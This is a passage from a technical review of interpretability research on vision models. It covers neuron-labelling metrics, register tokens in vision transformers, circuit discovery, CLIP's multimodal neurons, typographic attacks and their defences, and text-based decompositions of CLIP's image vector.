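Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, IoU, the closely related F1-score, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures involved rare concepts. If a unit fires for 10 images out of 10,000, and the description fits those 10 and 10 others, accuracy is still 99.9%, but IoU is only 0.5. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, whose features are meant to fire rarely.

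The result casts doubt on much of the earlier evidence. The human ratings of Network Dissection's labels measure something close to recall, as do the ratings Oikarinen and Weng used for CLIP-Dissect. Correlation also fails when researchers compute it on a sample that is half top images and half random ones, as they commonly do to save money, because such a sample heavily over-represents the top images.

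Generated images create the opposite bias. *CoSy* (2024) scores a description by generating images from it and comparing the unit's activation on them with its activation on other images. If a unit responds to all cats and the description is "black cat", the unit fires on every generated image. Few of the other images contain cats of any colour, so the score is nearly perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues group the MAIA paper's evaluation with CoSy's. A high score on either is good evidence that the described thing excites the unit, but little evidence of what else does.

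A second comparison tested whether each metric scored the correct descriptions of known units higher than wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation is therefore the best default, but it needs a label for every image in a representative sample, including the many that don't activate the unit. Human labels are expensive, so a model often has to supply them. If CLIP supplies both the description and the labels used to check it, the same mistake can occur in both and go unnoticed.

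## Inside vision transformers, and what changes when language methods are applied to images

A unit in InceptionV1 depends on a fixed part of the image. A token in a vision transformer can depend on any part of the image after the first layer, because an attention head can move information between any two patches. Some heads are local and put most of their weight on neighbouring patches, much like a convolutional filter, while others are global and draw on the whole image. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that attention lets a transformer combine information from across the image in its early layers. They also found that its layers resemble one another more than those of a convolutional network do, and that the residual connections carry features strongly from lower layers to higher ones.

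### How patch tokens come to hold class information

In a standard classifier, only the class token's final state determines the output, so nothing in training requires a patch token to keep describing its own patch. Many patch tokens end up with information about the whole image. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on one randomly chosen patch token per image. With ordinary tokens from DeiT3-M, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the classifier picked the correct class out of 1,000 for 69% of images, compared with 81% when it used the class token.

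A random patch often shows only grass or sky, so some of this information must come from elsewhere in the image. To locate it, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, gave each patch p the score

sₚ = (xₚ · c) / (|xₚ| |c|),

where xₚ is the patch token and c the class token, both at the end of the network. In a ViT-B/16, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the labelled object in only 42.7% of photographs, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. Yet the background pixels themselves mattered little. Masking the highest-scoring half of the patches in the photograph did not reduce accuracy, while masking the lowest-scoring ones reduced it sharply.

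Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into background tokens because the label applies to the whole image and global attention makes every token available. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the highest-scoring patch lay on the object more often (59.8% instead of 50.1%), but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. This supports the claim that global attention contributes to the spread, but it doesn't show that the class token gets its information from the background tokens, since both could have received it from the object. Distinguishing these explanations would require intervening on the tokens.

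### High-norm tokens and registers

A few background tokens have a norm, or vector length, about ten times that of other tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them while investigating a problem with DINOv2, a transformer that Meta trained without labels. DINOv2 performed well on most tasks but badly with LOST, a method for finding objects that had worked well with the earlier DINO. Maps of the class token's attention showed bright spots in empty parts of the background, and the tokens at these spots were the high-norm ones.

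In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as those in a plain wall. Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what information the tokens held.

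| Probe | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Class, dataset of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Class, dataset of cars | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| Class, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The high-norm tokens held less information about their own patch and much more about the whole image, although the difference on ImageNet was small. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn which patches are redundant and use those patches' tokens to store and process global information.

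If the model stores this information in patch tokens for lack of another place, adding extra tokens should free the patches. Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, which are extra tokens with a learned starting value, and discarded them at the output. They retrained DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) with registers, and the high norms disappeared from the patch tokens of all three. In DINOv2, the high norms appeared in the registers instead. On the aircraft dataset, a register gave 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from high-norm tokens in the same kind of model without registers.

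One register was enough to clean up the attention maps. The standard choice of four adds less than 2% to the computation. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object from 35.3% to 55.4% on one standard dataset, and raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. With OpenCLIP, LOST did slightly worse when registers were added. Some newer designs, such as *ViT-5* (2026), include four registers by default.

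Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed most of this for the largest DINOv2 but found high-norm tokens in several small models too, so size alone doesn't explain them. In DINOv2-L, they also saw bright spots in the attention map at tokens with ordinary norms. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classification. The idea that high-norm tokens store global information therefore fits the plain vision transformer better than its variants.

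Registers also do not remove the broader spread of class information. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, adding registers removed the high norms, but the highest-scoring patch was on the object slightly less often (41.5%, down from 42.7%).

### A repair without retraining

Retraining a large model to add four tokens takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the mechanism that creates the high norms so they could edit it in a model that was already trained. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norms jumped after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP had consistently large activations on the affected patches, and their activation maps matched the positions of the high-norm tokens almost perfectly.

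To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and kept those with the highest averages, ten in OpenCLIP. They called these register neurons. To move the high norm to a chosen token q, they changed each register neuron's activations a(p) to

a′(q) = maxₚ a(p), and a′(p) = 0 for every other token p.

The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to q. Jiang and colleagues could also arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart. Applying the same edit to randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when they were given the register neurons' large activations. The effect therefore depends on the particular direction that the register neurons add to the residual stream.

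The repair appends one token of zeros and moves the high norms there. With DINOv2, LOST's accuracy on the same dataset rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. With OpenCLIP, LOST's accuracy hardly changed, but the attention maps outlined objects better, with mean IoU rising from 34.7% to 40.0%. Setting the register neurons to zero instead lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the high norms, but they can be in the appended token rather than the image tokens.

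Because a high-norm token loses its local information, the edit can also hide part of an image from the model. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on an object, which may cause CLIP to misclassify it. Jiang and colleagues located the text with character-recognition software and moved the high norms onto it. The attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text in the photograph.

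Network Dissection and its successors name neurons by comparing their activations with image content, which is a problem for register neurons. A register neuron fires on plain sky and blank walls, so these methods might reasonably call it a background detector. Only an intervention reveals that it determines where a high-norm token forms.

It is less clear how much the model depends on the detailed contents of these tokens. Jiang and colleagues replaced the four trained registers of a DINOv2 model with one artificial token that kept only the largest value in each dimension. Its contribution to the last attention layer had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the original four. Much of a register's effect may therefore come from a few very large values, which act almost like a constant added to the attention output.

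The registers hold information about the particular image. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder to rebuild photographs from DINOv2's patch tokens and registers. When they replaced a photograph's registers with those from a recoloured copy but kept its patch tokens, the average colour of the rebuilt image shifted towards that of the copy. From registers alone, the decoder recovered some colour and texture but little of the objects. This shows that a trained decoder can use the information in the registers, but DINOv2 itself may use the registers differently.

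In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) argue instead that registers carry high-level meaning and high-norm patches carry texture. They trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of token. Removing the five most active register features changed the model's representation by 48%, compared with 0.3% for the patch features. But removing the five least active register features changed it by 47%, so the features' meanings are unlikely to explain the effect. The study also used DINOv2-small, in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found true outliers, and its "high-norm" tokens were just the top 2.37% by norm.

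### A logit lens without words

Methods from language models often need more than a change of input. The logit lens is a simple example. A language model ends with a matrix W that turns the last token state into one score for each word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a state z from an earlier layer,

scores = W z,

and the highest-scoring words suggest what the model would predict if it stopped there. It works because all layers add to the same residual stream.

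An image classifier's final matrix has a row for each class instead of each word. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023), by Vilas and colleagues, projects tokens into this space of class labels, which lets researchers follow a class through the layers and across the patches. The vocabulary is very limited, however, because ImageNet has many classes for dogs but none for fur, a curve or the left edge of an object. A token that represents a curve still gets 1,000 class scores, and one of them has to be the highest. The matrix was also fitted to the class token, so a low score on a patch token may mean only that the patch represents the class in another form.

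DINOv2 has no such matrix because it was trained without labels. Researchers have to train a probe instead, as Darcet and colleagues did, but a probe gives only correlational evidence. CLIP is more convenient because any phrase can serve as a label, and work on its attention heads makes use of this.

### Patching with pairs of images

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. In text, a researcher can replace "Paris" with "Rome" and leave the other words alone. A zebra in a photograph has no single token to replace because it covers many image patches. Those patches differ from one photograph to the next, so averaging results by token position means little.

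An easy way to make the second input for patching is to add random noise to the first. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing, a patching method from language models, to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. The results suggested that the later layers are causally relevant for all tokens. But adding noise produces images unlike any the model saw in training. If restoring one layer's activations restores the answer, that layer may carry the relevant information, or it may only repair the damage from the noise.

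*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), by Golovanevsky and colleagues, replaces noisy images with pairs of natural images that match except in the relevant meaning. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), by Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, uses photographs from which software has cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. These pairs keep the scene fixed, so the comparison excludes components that respond only to the background. But removing a zebra removes its stripes, legs and outline together, so the comparison can identify components that matter for recognising zebras but not which of these properties matters.

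Questions about relations between objects allow narrower comparisons. In a same-different task, a model judges whether two objects match, so a researcher can reverse the right answer by changing only one of them. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), by Lepori and colleagues, studies this task and argues that vision transformers represent relations between objects as well as recognising each object separately.

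Such experiments also require access to every head and layer of a model, and image models come in many formats. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit by Joseph and colleagues, provides a common interface for more than 75 model configurations, including CLIP, DINO and some video models. It keeps the naming conventions of TransformerLens, a widely used toolkit for language models, so researchers can more easily adapt their language-model code. Żukowska and colleagues used Prisma to apply two circuit-finding methods from language research to vision transformers.

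### Finding circuits automatically

The Circuits group traced connections by hand, which took months for one family of neurons. Żukowska and colleagues automated the search with a method called Vi-CD. They treat the attention heads and MLPs of a transformer as nodes and the contributions between them as edges. Let rᵤ(x) be the output of node u on the original photograph x, and rᵤ(x̃) its output on the copy without the object. A later node v then receives

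Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) rᵤ(x̃) ],

where iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Starting with all the edges, the method tries removing each in turn and leaves it out if the score for the correct class barely changes.

Suppose three nodes contribute 4, 1 and 0.5 to the score for "zebra" on the original photograph, and 0, 0.9 and 0.5 on the copy. Removing their edges lowers the score by 4, 0.1 and 0. With a cut-off of 0.2, only the first node's edge stays. The second node also contributes to the score, but it contributes nearly as much when there is no zebra in the picture.

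In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the model's edges kept nearly all of its accuracy on their class. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a zebra circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would also pass. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by showing that merged circuits for two classes can distinguish between them.

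Circuits found from different samples of photographs of the same class had an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8 between their sets of edges. Two 100-edge circuits that share 80 edges would score 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the model has several partly redundant ways to recognise a class. The circuits may also differ because the method removes edges one at a time, so an early choice between two interchangeable edges affects every later choice. In either case, a single run finds only one of several possible circuits for a class.

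The best evidence that the circuits matter comes from using them to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks. The method found a circuit from photographs with and without added text. Suppressing the text's effect along that circuit cut the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text was in a frame around the picture, clean accuracy fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size didn't give this protection.

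*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) connects individual neurons rather than whole heads and MLPs. For a given photograph, the method starts from neurons whose activation is in the top 1% compared with other photographs. It sets one such neuron to zero and looks for neurons in the next layer whose activation falls sharply. For each of these neurons, it checks how many of the images that most activate the first neuron also activate the second. If both the drop and the overlap are large enough, it connects the two neurons and continues from the second.

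For a photograph of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. In a ViT, a photograph of a cauliflower produced a circuit for round shapes, whose neurons also responded to balls, turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. These examples show that one picture can activate many concepts besides its class.

The circuits are coherent partly because the method only connects neurons that share their top images. It also ignores every case where removing a neuron raises the next neuron's activation. An automatic search with these rules would have missed the inhibition in InceptionV1's curve and dog-head circuits.

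Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, look for circuits behind concepts that have no visible form. They propose that CLIP recognises "angry" in an icon through concrete things such as fire. To trace this, they approximate each MLP with a transcoder and follow its features' contributions back from the final score. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input. Features for colours and shapes are the most common in every layer, but the share for objects and abstract ideas grows with depth. For icons that are mostly text, CLIP uses a separate path from simple shapes to text features.

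Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the correct label about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had a much smaller effect. The traced features therefore affect the prediction, but the feature labels are less certain. A language model listed what was visible in each icon, and a feature could only get a label from that list, which makes a sensible-looking path more likely. The transcoders also use 1,024 active features at a time to describe an output of 768 numbers, far more than the handful that would make a circuit easy to understand.

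## CLIP: neurons that join pictures and words, and a space with a gap

ImageNet's labels name objects, but internet captions also name the people in a photograph, the place and the mood. CLIP learned from such captions, and its image encoder has neurons that respond to all of these.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) examines the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mainly RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50. Neuron 244 of that model responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of Spider-Man, spiders, and images of the word "spider". By contrast, the person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. Goh and colleagues call neurons like 244 multimodal, although the image encoder receives the written word only as pixels.

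They checked 50 neurons from this layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6% not yet interpretable. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%. They used feature visualization and dataset examples to find out what each neuron responded to. They also rendered English words as images and listed the ones that activated the neuron most.

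### People, regions and emotions

A person neuron responds to one public or fictional figure. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. The Trump neuron responds to photographs and caricatures of him, to campaign hats, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence.

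Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces. Many also respond to the part of an unlabelled world map that shows their region. The regions range in size from the northern hemisphere to the US West Coast. By a conservative estimate, these neurons make up about 4% of the layer.

Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language and words. The happiness neuron, for example, responds to smiles and to the word "joy". English has many more words for emotions than the layer has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues asked how CLIP covers the rest. They approximated the similarity score as

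score ≈ xᵀ W t / (|x| |t|),

where x lists the neurons' activations, t is the text vector, and W is a fixed matrix. For a given sentence, W t assigns a weight to every neuron. For "I feel bored", the main weights are on a neuron for relaxation and one for grumpiness. For "I feel jealous", they are on success and grumpiness.

The approximation ignores where things are in the image, and the researchers cleaned up the lists by hand. As a causal check, they gave the encoder a blank image and raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion. The score for that emotion's word rose, as predicted.

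CLIP recognises some things that don't seem to have their own neuron or an obvious combination of neurons. OpenAI cites San Francisco as an example in its summary of the work. CLIP often identified staff members' photographs of the city, but the researchers didn't find a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination such as "California" plus "city".

Goh and colleagues compared the neurons they found in CLIP with neurons that Quiroga and colleagues recorded in people with epilepsy in 2005. One of those human neurons responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, recorded 3,581 neurons from 19 patients and found neurons that encode faces by shared visual features. This complicates the comparison, because neurons in these brain areas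 may depend more on appearance than the famous examples suggest. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes multimodal neurons in language models that receive images.

### Sorting a neuron's responses

A neuron that responds to both a face and a word is hard to visualize, because the optimiser tends to mix the two or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or architecture. They trained a linear probe on an earlier layer to distinguish images of that theme from ordinary ones. If g(x) is the earlier layer's activations, f the rest of the calculation up to the neuron, and w the probe's weights, they maximised

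f(g(x)) + w · ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The bracket contains each earlier activation times its effect on the neuron, so the second term rewards the theme mainly through activations that matter to the neuron. With the face theme, different emotion neurons produced smiling, crying or shocked faces. The presence of a face tells little about the neuron, because the second term asks for one, but the expression is informative.

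They also labelled real images from a neuron's whole range of activation by hand, using the same blind method that the Circuits group had used for a curve detector. They labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

This shows that the neuron's strongest responses are specific, but not how many pictures of Trump it misses. The researchers therefore also searched the web for photographs of people speaking at a microphone. The neuron's response roughly followed how closely people would associate each speaker with Trump. Images of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags were among those that produced the lowest values before ReLU. After ReLU, later layers can't use this neuron's output to distinguish these images from others that leave it inactive.

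The same procedure gave a less tidy result for a neuron that Goh and colleagues had labelled "East Africa". Flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. A label based only on the top images would have missed most of what this neuron responds to in ordinary photographs.

### Harmful associations

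Some of the neurons link groups of people with other concepts in ways that would be offensive in a caption. One responds to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check that this link wasn't limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues took the whole layer's activations for an image of each word and subtracted the average over 10,000 words. The resulting vector for "terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror".

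OpenAI also lists an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. In the analysis of emotion words, the weights for "confident" included a neuron for overweight people, and those for "pressured" included one for Asian culture.

These findings are warnings about what CLIP may do, and don't measure how often this happens. Goh and colleagues note that a neuron for a sensitive topic could even be useful. For instance, one that responds to hate speech might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

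### Typographic errors

Multimodal neurons may also explain why CLIP can mistake a pictured object for a word written over it. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave iPod a probability of 95.5% and meerkat 0.2%. With "pizza" written over a photograph of a chihuahua, it gave pizza 83.7%.

To measure how often this works, they added words to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified them with a linear probe trained on CLIP's activations. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top class to the intended one.

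| Added text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues looked for effective attacks, so an average word would fool CLIP less often. But they found all of these attacks except "shark" by inspecting neurons. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so they predicted that adding dollar signs to an image would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The later part of the model receives a high activation from that neuron in either case and may have little other information to distinguish the two. The prediction was correct, which supports this explanation. A stronger test would be to remove the neuron and repeat the attack.

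In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on OpenCLIP's vision transformers, removing attention heads instead of neurons. They first trained linear probes on the class token at every layer, some to predict the object and others the added word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually. Accuracy for the word stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half of the network, to over 99% at the end. Attention layers raised the probes' accuracy, while MLPs tended to lower it.

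Next they looked for the heads responsible. They wrote words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

T = average over images of ( Σ Aₜ over text patches / Σ Aₜ over all patches ),

where Aₜ is the class token's attention to patch t. A few heads had very high scores, all in the second half of the network. Hufe and colleagues then removed heads from the highest score down, skipping those whose removal didn't help against the attacks and stopping before accuracy on clean photographs fell by a full percentage point. Removing a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero.

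In ViT-B this took only 8 of 144 heads. Accuracy on attacked photographs from 100 ImageNet classes rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, and accuracy on clean ones stayed about the same. Removing 29 of ViT-L's 288 heads also helped against real attacks, raising accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on photographs with misleading words on sticky notes. In a model for diagnosing skin lesions, added words cut accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it back to 81.4%.

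Hufe and colleagues also kept the heads but changed their attention. Making the class token attend more to itself and less to the patches weakened the attacks, and the reverse change strengthened them. This is good evidence that the heads carry the word from the patches to the class token.

But removing these heads makes the model much worse at recognising words. On a word-recognition test with a short list of candidates, ViT-B's accuracy fell by 30.5 percentage points, to 25.0%. Simply detecting and blurring the text was a better defence at every model size tested. This weakens the practical case for the method, but not the evidence about the heads. The patch tokens also still contain the word, so removing the heads may not protect a vision-language model that uses those tokens.

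### The image vector as a sum

Hufe and colleagues chose heads by where they attend. Another approach is to look at what each head adds to CLIP's final image vector, which is in the same space as the text vectors. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for OpenCLIP's vision transformers. The residual stream is a sum, so the image vector is one too:

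M(I) = P z₀ + Σₗ P Aₗ + Σₗ P Fₗ.

Here z₀ is the class token at the start, Aₗ and Fₗ are what the attention and MLP of layer l add to the class token, and P is the matrix that projects the result into the common space. The attention terms split further, into a contribution from every head h and token i:

Σₗ P Aₗ = Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ cᵢₗₕ, with cᵢₗₕ = P αᵢₗₕ Vₗₕ zᵢ.

The head's fixed matrix Vₗₕ multiplies the token's vector zᵢ, and αᵢₗₕ is the attention the token receives from the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues treat the normalisation steps separately. Each contribution c is a vector in the common space, so its dot product with a text vector measures how much that head and token raise the text's score. Summing over tokens gives a head's total, and summing over heads and layers gives a token's total.

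Suppose CLIP has to classify a photograph of a landbird in front of a lake as either "waterbird" or "landbird". A head that responds to shape adds −2 to the waterbird score minus the landbird score, one that responds to colour adds −1, and one that responds to location adds +4. The total is +1, so CLIP classifies the bird as a waterbird. If the location head adds +0.5 in an average photograph, replacing its contribution with that average changes the total to −2.5, and CLIP classifies the bird correctly.

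Mean ablation replaces a contribution with its average over many images. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of all MLPs in ViT-L, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Ablating the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four also had little effect. Almost everything added directly to the image vector therefore comes from the last four attention layers, which have a total of 64 heads in ViT-L.

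To describe these heads, they wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with a head's outputs for many images and a pool of about 3,500 sentences, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every sentence's vector with every output.
2. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most between images.
3. Remove that sentence's direction from all the outputs and all the other sentences.

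Suppose a head outputs (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) for four images, and three sentences have the directions (1, 0) for "a red object", (0.96, 0.28) for "a scarlet object" and (0, 1) for "a striped object". The variances of the dot products are 9, about 8.4 and 1, so TextSpan chooses "red" first. Removing that direction leaves outputs of (0, 1) and (0, −1) and changes "scarlet" to (0, 0.28). The variance is now about 0.08 for "scarlet" and 1 for "striped", so TextSpan chooses "striped" next. The third step keeps the algorithm from filling the list with synonyms.

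For some heads, the top sentences shared a theme. Those for one head in ViT-L included "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", while those for other heads described colours, textures, numbers or places. Gandelsman and colleagues then kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its 60 chosen sentences, and replaced everything else in the image vector with its average. Accuracy was still 72.8%, so the sentences capture most of what matters for this task, although 60 sentences per head is a lot for a person to read.

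The themes are less certain than this accuracy. ChatGPT wrote the sentences, and when the researchers noticed a pattern such as colour, they asked it for more sentences of that kind, which made a consistent list more likely. They also report that many heads had no clear theme.

Applying the themes to a task is a better test of them. The Waterbirds dataset places birds on backgrounds that often don't match their habitat. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the heads whose sentences described locations, which raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Part of this gain didn't depend on the labels, because ablating ten random heads raised accuracy to 57.7% in the best of five trials. In ViT-B and ViT-H, ablating the labelled heads raised accuracy by only 5 to 6 percentage points more than ablating random ones.

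Adding up the contributions by token instead of by head shows which parts of an image raise the score for a text. Applying a simple cut-off to these contributions separated objects from their backgrounds with 75.2% of pixels correct and a mean IoU of 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. This suggests that in CLIP the tokens that contribute most to an object's score tend to lie on the object, even though tokens in late layers can contain information from anywhere in the image.

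### What direct contributions leave out

The decomposition credits each contribution to the last component that wrote it. Suppose an MLP in layer 9 adds information about snow to a patch token, and a head in layer 11 copies it to the class token. The direct contribution is attributed entirely to the head, and mean-ablating the MLP's direct contribution changes nothing because the head still receives the original input. So the MLPs' small direct effect doesn't mean that they have little effect on the output overall.

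The obvious remedy is to change a neuron's output and let the rest of the network respond. This measures its whole indirect effect, but other neurons often hold the same information, and later layers can make up for the change. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured something in between. They followed a neuron's output through each later attention head and from there straight to the image vector:

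φ(I) = Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ ( pᵢ αᵢₗₕ ) ( P Vₗₕ w ),

where pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, w is the vector the neuron writes, and the sums run over all later layers and heads and all tokens. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

Mean-ablating these second-order effects for all neurons in layer 9 of a ViT-B/32 left an ImageNet accuracy of 29.6%, while mean-ablating the neurons' indirect effects left 52.3%. Accuracy probably stayed higher in the second case because later layers compensated. The second-order measure is therefore better for finding out what neurons contribute, but it overstates how much removing them would harm the working model.

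Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. The effect lay roughly along a single direction, which the researchers described as a weighted sum of text vectors. Many of these descriptions mixed unrelated things, such as one that included a yacht, a convertible and a pinstriped suit.

To test the descriptions, the researchers looked for concepts that shared neurons with the wrong class and used an image generator to add those concepts to pictures. About 23% of the dog pictures made CLIP choose "deer" over "dog", compared with 0.3% when the concepts came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the success rate was only 5% to 8%. The descriptions therefore have some predictive value, but it was modest for most pairs.

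The method still leaves out a neuron's effect on other neurons and on where later heads attend. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied a similar idea to the ResNet versions of CLIP, where Goh and colleagues had found multimodal neurons. They paired each neuron with each head of the attention layer that follows and found that only a small share of the pairs contributed significantly to the output.

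### Models without a text encoder

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the 2023 decomposition to models such as DeiT and DINOv2, which have no text encoder. They wrote a program that splits a model's final vector into contributions c₁, c₂, … from its components. They then trained a linear map fᵢ for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. The maps minimise

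average of [ 1 − cos( Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), z ) ] + λ Σ ‖ fᵢᵀ fᵢ − 1 ‖,

where z is CLIP's vector and 1 the identity matrix. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could exaggerate a minor part of a component's output, and a texture component might come out looking like a shape component.

For a DeiT trained on ImageNet, they could compare the resulting descriptions with ones based on the model's own class vectors. On average, 18.5% of each component's top ten descriptions matched exactly, versus 8% when all components shared one unrestricted map. Some of the others were near matches, but single descriptions from this method are unreliable.

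The ablations are easier to trust because they don't depend on the maps. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated layers one by one, starting from the last. ImageNet accuracy soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but in models trained on ImageNet it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated. The ImageNet-trained models seem to write useful information in many layers, so the concentration in CLIP's last four attention layers isn't a general property of vision transformers. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that several components often encode the same property, such as location, and that one component may encode several properties. They therefore rank components for each property instead of giving each component a fixed role.

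### Writing an image vector as a list of words

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know what the final vector contains. SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, writes the vector z as a sum of a few text vectors. It finds the weights w that minimise

‖ C w − z ‖² + 2λ Σ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

The columns of C are the vectors of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases from captions. The formula is much like the one for a sparse autoencoder, but researchers fix the dictionary in advance instead of training it on CLIP's activations and naming its entries afterwards. A typical image gets 5 to 20 of these words and phrases.

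Bhalla and colleagues used the method to examine a dataset as well as the model. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts in the class "woman". They checked the class's 600 photographs and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. They also edited vectors by setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at telling whether a person wore glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell from 97% to only 96%.

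The short list of words preserves much of CLIP's classification accuracy. But the vector rebuilt from it isn't very similar to the original, and the word dictionary often does no better than random directions when measured by cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly non-semantic information, such as lighting or camera angle. Their results show that some of it has meaning, because adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary clearly improved accuracy on ImageNet. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that CLIP's vector lacks the concept.

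### The modality gap

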